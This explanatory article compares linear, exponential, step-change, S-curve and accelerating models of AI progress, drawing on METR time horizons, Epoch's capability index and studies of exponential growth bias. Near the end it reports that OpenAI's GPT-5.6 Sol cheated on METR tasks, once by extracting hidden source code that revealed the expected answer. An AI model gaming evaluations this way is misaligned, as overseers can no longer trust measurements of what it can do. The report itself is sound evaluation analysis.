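# Judging the pace of AI progress: linear, exponential and step-change frameworks

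## What linear, exponential and step-change progress mean

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the abilities of AI systems grow. Researchers usually track it by testing frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers). Judging from those scores how fast the field is moving, or where it will be in two years, also requires assuming a shape of growth: the same gain each year, the same multiple each year, a sudden jump, a levelling off, or growth that feeds on itself. Much of the disagreement about the pace of AI arises because people assume different shapes.

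In 2026, informed readers drew very different conclusions from a single chart. The chart, by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, plots each model's release date against its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's figures for 15 leading models with a curve that levels off. On this curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025. The researchers considered both this curve and METR's exponential trend plausible. The newest model in their data dated from November 2025.

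Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, told a New York Times reporter that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". The article also appeared in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Gary Marcus also saw little sign of a break in the trend. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the model behind the panic, was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. However, Marcus does not expect the doublings to last.

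Joel Becker, who also works at METR, read the same chart as a warning. After Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record in February, he told Sky News "that it appears not to be slowing down, that it is accelerating", in a report Coast FM ran as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). He did not think that AI could yet improve itself. But in a New York Times article republished by The Star, METR's researchers gave odds of under 1% to around 10% that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would start in 2026. Mother Jones reported that by November Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expected the explosion in 2027, while OpenAI had measured only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress.

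### Five shapes and their formulas

In the formulas below, y is the quantity under measurement, t is time and a is the value at the start.

In the linear framework, capability rises by the same amount every period. Capability at time t is y = a + bt, where a is the starting level and b is the gain per period. For example, progress is linear if scores rise by ten points every year.

The exponential framework assumes that a quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period: y = a·2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time. Two measurements are enough to estimate D, which is the time between them divided by the number of doublings, log₂(y₂/y₁). METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. When METR revised its estimates early in 2026, the time horizons of newer models were doubling about every three and a half months, which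 is the roughly tenfold yearly growth in the title of the post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a difference of a few months in doubling time has a large effect after a year or two.

A step change is a break in a trend. Before the break at time s, the quantity follows y = a + bt; from then on it follows y = a + bt + c + d(t − s). Here c is a level shift, a one-off jump that leaves the pace unchanged, and d is a slope change, a lasting change in the pace. Either can occur alone. For a break in an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithm of y.

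The usual candidate for a recent break is reasoning models, which first came out in September 2024 and are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore includes, among its eight candidate curves, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning. With few data points, a step change is easy to confuse with an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single step at Mythos with no change of rate. He was always sceptical of that reading, and he considers it untenable now that METR's November assessment of the company has added unreleased models to the chart. That assessment put Anthropic's recent pace at roughly twice its earlier one.

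An S-curve starts out exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form, the logistic or sigmoid curve, is y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the early growth rate and m is the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest and y is half of K. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential with a doubling time of 0.69/r.

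That last property makes the plateau reading of METR's chart easy to check. If growth peaked in June 2025, the ceiling is twice the June 2025 value. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out two months later, had a time horizon of about three hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a curve that passes near GPT-5 has to level off below six hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February was about twelve hours. METR had changed some of its tasks in between, and the newer estimate has a very wide error range, but a point at twice the implied ceiling is strong evidence against that curve, though not against an S-curve with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling.

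Accelerating, or superexponential, growth is growth whose doubling time shrinks. In one version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, which gives y = a/(1 − t/T)^k, where T is the time at which the formula reaches infinity and k depends on how fast the doublings shorten. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, so T is ten years and k is about 6.6. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before T. People who expect this shape usually have in mind a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.

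### Why early points do not settle the shape

If a quantity measures 1 at the start and 2 a year later, linear growth (equal yearly gains) would take it to 3 and then 4 over the next two years, while exponential growth (equal yearly multiples) would take it to 4 and then 8. Both fit the first two measurements exactly, as do the other three shapes in this table. The step change is a level shift of 1 during the second year, the S-curve has a ceiling of 10, and in the accelerating row each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

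| Shape | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Step change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| S-curve | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Accelerating | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 29 | 415 |

A third measurement of 4, if exact, would rule out the straight line and fit the step change and the exponential equally well. An error of 10% either way would make the S-curve and the accelerating curve possible again. The forecasts diverge most in the years for which nobody has data yet, and by year 6 the largest value is about sixty times the smallest.

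Measurements of AI have errors well above 10%. Becker told Sky News that METR was "increasingly nervous" about its figures because it was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. An essayist at Econlib (2005), discussing a much older forecast of explosive growth, asked how anyone would know they were on the fast path until they were almost there. In the toy series, they would not know for the first two years.

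### The log scale

Equal distances on a log scale stand for equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log₂ y = log₂ a + t/D, a straight line with a slope of 1/D. METR's chart has a log scale, so the straight line that surprised Barnes represents a constant doubling time. Constant gains would produce a curve that flattens.

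Rounded time horizons show the difference. GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about 4 minutes, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 40 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours. On an ordinary axis twelve centimetres tall, GPT-4 is less than a millimetre above the bottom, o1 is at 7 millimetres, GPT-5 is at 3 centimetres and Opus 4.6 is at the top, so nearly all the growth seems to happen in the last year. On a log scale, the gaps depend on the ratios between horizons, which are 10, 4.5 and 4, so the first gap is the largest. The ordinary axis therefore makes the recent gains look more dramatic than the log scale does, contrary to a commenter under Marcus's post who complained that the log scale creates the drama and that an ordinary axis would show steady incremental gains.

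A log scale also shows changes in the growth rate, though some are hard to see. Between neighbouring models in that short series, the doubling times are roughly 6.3, 3.7 and 3.0 months, so the line bends upward. Estimates from pairs of rounded figures are crude, and the bend could be a one-time change in slope or the start of accelerating growth. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, gives the example of the frontier AI companies' combined revenue, which looks close to a straight line on a log chart even though it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026. Its doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

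"Linear" and "exponential" describe how a quantity grows on a given scale, not AI as such. Epoch AI fits its curves to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so its linear curve represents exponential growth in hours and its exponential curve represents double-exponential growth. Two analysts using different scales could therefore report linear and exponential progress from the same data without disagreeing.

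The shape of a progress curve depends as much on the quantity plotted as on the scale. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so it must level off even if the models keep improving at the same rate. Progress can also look different per year than per dollar. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, observed that "linear returns in capability" required more and more expensive computing power. Much of that power goes into training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A capability score that rises linearly over time may therefore show sharply diminishing returns when plotted against compute.

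Equal distances on a chart may not mean equal progress, even when the scale is well chosen. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the chart. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

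### Kurzweil's contrast

The popular idea that naive people think linearly and informed people think exponentially comes largely from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) contrasted the "intuitive linear" view of technology with the "historical exponential" view. He argued that people expect the current rate of progress to continue because an exponential looks like a straight line over a brief span, and recent experience dominates memory. He illustrated this with the growth of the internet. The public did not notice when it quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, but everybody noticed when it quadrupled from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, even though the two increases look the same on a log scale.

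The psychological half of the argument has held up reasonably well, and it applies to experts too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported that the software-engineering forecasts she made on 14 January for the whole year already felt much too conservative a month later.

The historical half of Kurzweil's contrast is weaker. He applied it to "technological progress" in general, predicting that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. No one can check that prediction, because progress in general has no unit. He did give a unit for computers, speed per dollar, and reported that its doubling time fell from three years to two and then to one. That is accelerating growth by the definitions above, so his contrast uses one name for two different shapes of growth.

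It also leaves out the plateau. Kurzweil knew that any single method exhausts its potential, but he held that a new one then takes over and the exponential continues. Ge and colleagues describe almost the same pattern, in which reasoning took over as gains from larger models and more data faded, but they stress that nothing guarantees the next breakthrough. Marcus calls the opposite of the intuitive linear mistake the "trillion pound baby fallacy", which is to assume that a baby that doubles its weight in four months will keep doubling it until college. Each position describes an error that people do make, so choosing between them takes evidence about the particular quantity.

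### The order of work

To judge a claim about pace, an analyst first identifies the measure and its scale, because the claim has no definite meaning without them. The analyst then considers what each shape would require and what supports it, including shapes the claimant has not mentioned. A flexible enough curve will fit any past, so it is fairer to compare how well each curve predicts held-out data, the observations kept back when fitting it. Projection comes after this test, and if several shapes pass, the projection should be a range. The last step is to check the projection against real work. METR's headline figures concern software tasks at a 50% success rate, and Sky News remarked that a business running on a system with that record would not last very long.

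## Choosing what to measure and on which scale

Most claims about the pace of AI progress rely on METR's time horizons, an index such as the ECI, or percentage scores from a single benchmark. The same models can show exponential growth when measured in hours, steady gains in index points, and a surge followed by a stall in percentage scores. The differences come from how each measure turns successes and failures into a number.

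### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR has kept the method and increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program scores the answer.

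METR first times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on expert estimates for those. Because the people it hires do not know the project beforehand, a two-hour task is two hours of work for a freelancer or a new employee, and probably less for someone who knows the code.

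Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because some tasks are variants of one another, METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

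For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 11 hours 59 minutes and β works out at about 0.6, so the curve predicts 60% success on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Predicted success falls gradually between those lengths, passing 50% at about 12 hours.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

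To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly redraws its task families, tasks and attempts at random, refits the curve and records how much h varies. The intervals are wide. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### How the ECI is built

The ECI uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its basic form, the chance of a correct answer is

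p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Epoch AI applies the formula to whole benchmarks, with a model's score in place of p, and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores at once.

Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. If an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new model were both tested on a hard benchmark, the fit can place all three on one scale. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks have saturated.

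Epoch does not tie ability on the ECI to an outside quantity such as human time. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off in which the ECI can combine many benchmarks but its scores are harder to interpret. The zero point is a convention, since adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. An ECI twice as high therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as capable, and the ECI has no meaningful doubling time. Rates of gain can still be compared. If a company's models gained 10 points one year and 20 the next, they improved twice as fast on that scale in the second year.

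Steady gains on such a scale are compatible with an exponentially growing time horizon. METR's formula is the item-response formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every year, so does log h, and the horizon grows exponentially. A straight line on the ECI and a straight line on METR's log-scale chart can therefore describe the same progress, but only to the extent that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and that Epoch's benchmarks and METR's tasks measure the same abilities.

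### The same progress on three benchmarks

Percentage scores distort steady progress in a predictable way. In the invented example below, ability rises by one unit per year, and a stays at 1. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of −2, the medium one 0 and the hard one 2. The last row assumes that each additional unit of ability multiplies the time horizon by four.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
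|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium benchmark | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Easy benchmark | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard benchmark | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Time horizon | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 64 h |

On the medium benchmark, the yearly gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 points, and the next two would be about 7 and 3. Someone following only that benchmark would report that progress sped up and then nearly stopped. On the easy benchmark, progress would appear to slow from the start, and on the hard one it would appear to speed up. Researchers tend to replace benchmarks as models approach the top score, so a chart of new benchmarks is likely to look like the hard row and a chart of old ones like the easy row.

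Converting each score to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes the distortion. The medium scores become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 again. But the conversion works poorly near 0% and 100%. On a 100-question test, going from 98 correct answers to 99 raises the log-odds by 0.7, which is most of a year's progress in this example. A single faulty question could hide or create that gain.

### Whether every doubling is an equal step

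METR's curve treats every doubling of the time a task takes humans, t, as an equal increase in difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data for 26 AI models. They started with a version of METR's curve in which all the models share one slope. They then replaced log t with a flexible function of log t, also shared by all the models, which can bend or flatten but cannot fall as tasks get longer.

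Their second version models each task's difficulty as the value predicted from its human time, plus adjustments for its family and for the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model eight times on one task therefore yields much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

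To compare the versions, the two statisticians split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Both new versions scored better than the starting point on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was within the margin of error.

Horizons of a few minutes are the most affected by the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where even a tenfold gain takes little extra ability. But Nguyen and Fithian's other main result suggests that METR's chart does not exaggerate the progress of the GPT-4 era. When they rescaled their ability estimates to fit the chart, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). By fitting a straight line through the flat stretch, METR had in effect plotted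 ability and labelled it in minutes and hours. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the individual labels. GPT-4's "4 minutes" is a doubtful guide to which tasks it could do, but its position relative to later models holds up well.

### The success rate

METR also publishes time horizons at 80% success. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope β. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was roughly 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

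Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary, low bar, and that a chart using it does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He would like results at 95% or 99%. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a time horizon of about 18 minutes at 90% and 5 minutes at 95%, but these figures are illustrative because METR's curve fits very easy tasks badly. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

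The objection has less force against claims about pace. If all models share the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two trends are parallel on a log scale and have the same doubling time. Evidence suggests this is roughly right. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates, and when Alexander Barry compared different curves for a March note by METR (2026), the one with a common slope best predicted results on held-out task families. If so, a stricter success rate mainly delays when models reach a given task length. A tenfold gap is a little over three doublings, or about a year at recent rates.

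### Which models count

METR draws its trend through record-setting models, those with the longest time horizon at release. When METR (2026) introduced the enlarged task set in January, 11 of the 14 models it re-estimated were record-setters. Record-setters are the right choice for tracking the limit of what AI can do. A line through every release would also include small, cheap models, and its slope would depend partly on how many such models companies chose to launch.

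Choosing only record-setting models for the trend line introduces a bias of its own. An overestimate can make an ordinary model a record-setter, and an underestimate can keep a better model off the trend line. Larger measurement errors inflate the records more, and METR's errors are largest for the newest models.

The record also has gaps. In early September 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon, and METR warned readers not to treat the published results as a complete list of the most capable models. The version tested can also differ from the one released under the same name. METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Barry said in a forum comment that it seemed "notably less capable" than the version Anthropic launched on 7 April.

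Including unreleased models can further change estimates of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic included three internal models that finished training between July and October. METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, which Zvi takes from Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, was about 1.7. The difference between the estimates is small compared with the interval, so the extra models matter mainly because they weaken the case for a single step at Mythos.

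Outsiders usually see only public models, plotted by release date. If companies start holding models back for longer, public progress will appear to slow even when internal progress has not. An analyst who adds unreleased models at the date they finished training, but leaves the others at their release dates, makes the end of the curve too steep.

### Near a test's ceiling

A test can measure a model's ability only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. METR's enlarged task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing the set as "nearly saturated" in a progress report.

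Opus 4.6 came out that month. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval around the model's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates. Adding long tasks helps reduce this uncertainty. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31, the upper limit for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

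With so few long tasks, the results are sensitive to details of the analysis. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The old procedure penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the set, so a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The error had also tended to shorten weak models' horizons, which made the trend a little too steep.

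In his March note, Barry examines several other sources of error, most of which also lengthen recent 50% horizons. In one test, he altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. In the real data, a few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and with few long tasks to constrain it, the curve crossed 50% too late. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

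A few tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a small group of machine-learning research tasks on which the model scored exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine.

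The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too high, because tasks whose lengths METR overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the range. To gauge the effect, he added increasing amounts of random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. He warns against relying on the exact figure, since the right adjustment could be much smaller or larger.

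The adjusted figure removes the final acceleration in the short series from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, in which each doubling time was shorter than the last. Barry found that errors in task length made little difference before Opus 4.5, so GPT-5 can stay at three hours. The last doubling time then rises from 3.0 months to about 4.5, longer than the 3.7 months before it. With private tasks only, the same adjustment puts Opus 4.6 at 5 hours 20 minutes, just below the six-hour limit implied by the plateau curve of Ge and colleagues. Opus 4.6 is therefore weaker evidence against that curve than it would be at its headline figure.

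Claude Mythos Preview set the next record, with a horizon that Marcus gives as 16 hours. METR added the early version to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Some commentators said that Mythos had broken the chart, but Marcus correctly replied that there was plenty of room left at 80% success, where horizons are much shorter. This makes the stricter threshold useful when a model nears the limit of what the tasks can measure, although Barry's results show that it is also sensitive to the choice of curve.

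With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the difficulty was cheating. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
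| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using that conclusion as evidence that the trend continued would therefore be circular.

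### The November 2026 task set

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that call for judgment.

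*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate. They also come from a different set of tasks, so joining them directly to the old series is risky. When METR last enlarged its task set, in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, but the measured doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

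Longer tasks should include some that the newest models fail, which the old set could no longer reliably provide. It is unclear whether a doubling of the time horizon means the same thing on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time beyond the old limit of about 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off again there, time horizons would rise quickly with little gain in ability, and if it rose steeply, they would appear to stall.

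## Equal gains each year: the linear framework

Many people make linear forecasts out of habit, expecting next year's gain in hours or percentage points to match last year's. Others base them on the theory that capability grows with the logarithm of the resources that go into AI, so exponentially growing resources produce steady gains. The two groups usually draw their straight lines on different scales, and the choice of scale largely determines how accurate the forecasts are.

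The four models in the short series of time horizons also have ECI scores, which allow a simple check of linear forecasts. A line through the scores of GPT-4 and o1, extended to GPT-5's release date, gives a forecast for GPT-5. A line through the scores of o1 and GPT-5, extended in the same way, gives a forecast for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | ECI forecast | ECI score | Time horizon forecast | Time horizon |
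|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148.6 | 150.0 | 53 min | 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.7 | 155.0 | 4 h 50 min | 12 h |

The forecasts miss by 1.4 and 0.7 points on the ECI, or about five and three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The forecasts in hours are too low by factors of 3.4 and 2.5. Barry's adjusted estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 reduces the second factor to 1.6, but that is still a far worse miss than on the ECI.

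### Logarithmic returns to resources

In its simplest form, the theory is S = S₀ + k·log₁₀ C, where S is a capability score, C is the amount of compute and k is the gain from a tenfold rise in compute. If compute grows by a factor of g every year, log₁₀ C rises by log₁₀ g every year, so the score rises by k·log₁₀ g. That is a straight line in time. Suppose k is 10 and compute grows tenfold every two years:

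| Year | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 130 |

The score rises five points a year throughout, even though each extra unit of compute adds far less over time. The first ten points take 9 extra units of compute, the next ten take 90 and the ten after that take 900.

Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, training data and compute, support this shape. They are usually power laws, in which each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible part of the error by the same number. If that number is 0.9, a reducible error of 100 falls to 90, then 81, then about 73. These reductions are nearly equal, so over a few tenfold increases a power law looks much like a logarithm. Benchmark scores depend less directly on compute than text prediction does, so scaling laws make linear progress plausible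 but don't guarantee it. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* makes the looser claim that exponentially larger inputs can lead to large advances in performance.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress is linear rather than exponential because returns to resources are logarithmic. He stresses that strongly diminishing returns are not a plateau. Progress stays steady as long as resources grow exponentially, and slows only as that growth slows. In his view, people keep thinking that AI has hit a plateau because they expect quality to improve without large increases in resources, and because frequent small releases make it hard to see how much has changed over two or three years.

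Nesov also uses this argument to forecast a slowdown. Funding cannot grow at its present rate for long, but he expects the price-performance of chips to keep improving exponentially, as it has for decades under Moore's law. He suggests that progress would therefore stay linear but slow to about a third of its present pace after 2029–2032, so an improvement like that of the previous two and a half years would take about eight.

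In the formula, progress slows to a third of its pace if the yearly growth factor of compute falls to its cube root. Compute that had quadrupled every year, for example, would grow by only about 60% a year. If the theory is right, a drastic slowdown in investment would therefore slow capability much less. A third of the recent pace on the ECI would still be almost five points a year.

Nesov calls his claim non-quantitative and makes exceptions for cases where AI crosses some capability threshold or researchers find an algorithmic improvement that is more than incremental. He concedes that METR's time horizon seems to grow at least exponentially, but he thinks most other benchmarks, along with people's impressions, fit a line better.

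### The steady rise of the public ECI frontier

The ECI supplies the numbers that Nesov leaves out. In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out. An earlier estimate, for the period starting in April 2024, was about 15. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a year's progress is about 70% of the gap between those two models.

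Epoch fitted its line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All of them fall within 2.2 points of the line, or about eight weeks of progress. The index rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5, so the trend has no visible bend. Extended to the start of 2027, the line reaches 170, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model at that date runs from 166 to 176.

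This is good evidence that public progress has been linear on this scale for almost two years, but weaker evidence for logarithmic returns, because Epoch plots the index against time rather than resources. Among models without reasoning, the frontier had risen by only 6 points a year. For resources alone to explain the change from 6 to 14 points a year, their yearly growth factor would have had to more than square, for instance from 3 to 13. Reasoning may instead be one of the algorithmic improvements for which Nesov makes an exception. If so, the theory explains why progress is steady between such improvements but cannot predict when the next one will come. The steady rate also applies only to public models, and Anthropic's internal index, which includes unreleased ones, has recently sped up.

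### What an equal step is worth

Another commenter replied to Nesov that progress is exponential in a natural sense, because capabilities are rising at a rate that brings exponentially increasing impact, such as economic value. On this view, the straight line is a property of the index, and each equal step along it has larger practical effects than the one before.

Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, give some support to the reply. Between o1 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 7.3 points and the time horizon by 2 hours 20 minutes. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by only 5 points, but the time horizon rose by 9 hours, or by more than four and a half hours on Barry's adjusted estimate.

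Nesov answered that the total economic value of any new technology grows exponentially at first, as adoption spreads, so such growth is not evidence that AI is special. This is a fair point about the cause, but it matters less to people deciding how to prepare, who need to know how large the effects will be, whether they come from better models or wider adoption. A straight line on the ECI does not mean the effects will be small. METR's chart does not directly measure economic value either, since a task twice as long is not always worth twice as much.

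### Exponential growth bias

Psychologists have studied the linear habit under the name exponential growth bias. In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for 1970 to 1974, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate for 1979. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so continuing the pattern gives roughly 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

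Repeating the last yearly gain of 93 would have given an estimate of 613. Many people's estimates are even further off. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarizes earlier work as showing that people do multiply by a constant factor, but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. For the pollution index, a fifth would mean growth of 22% a year instead of 172%, and an estimate of about 400 for 1979. The name "linear" therefore somewhat overstates how well people extrapolate. Giving people more data points did not improve their estimates.

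In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked participants how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five days in March 2020. The average answers rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Participants were recalling recent news rather than forecasting, so the bias affects how people remember growth as well as how they project it.

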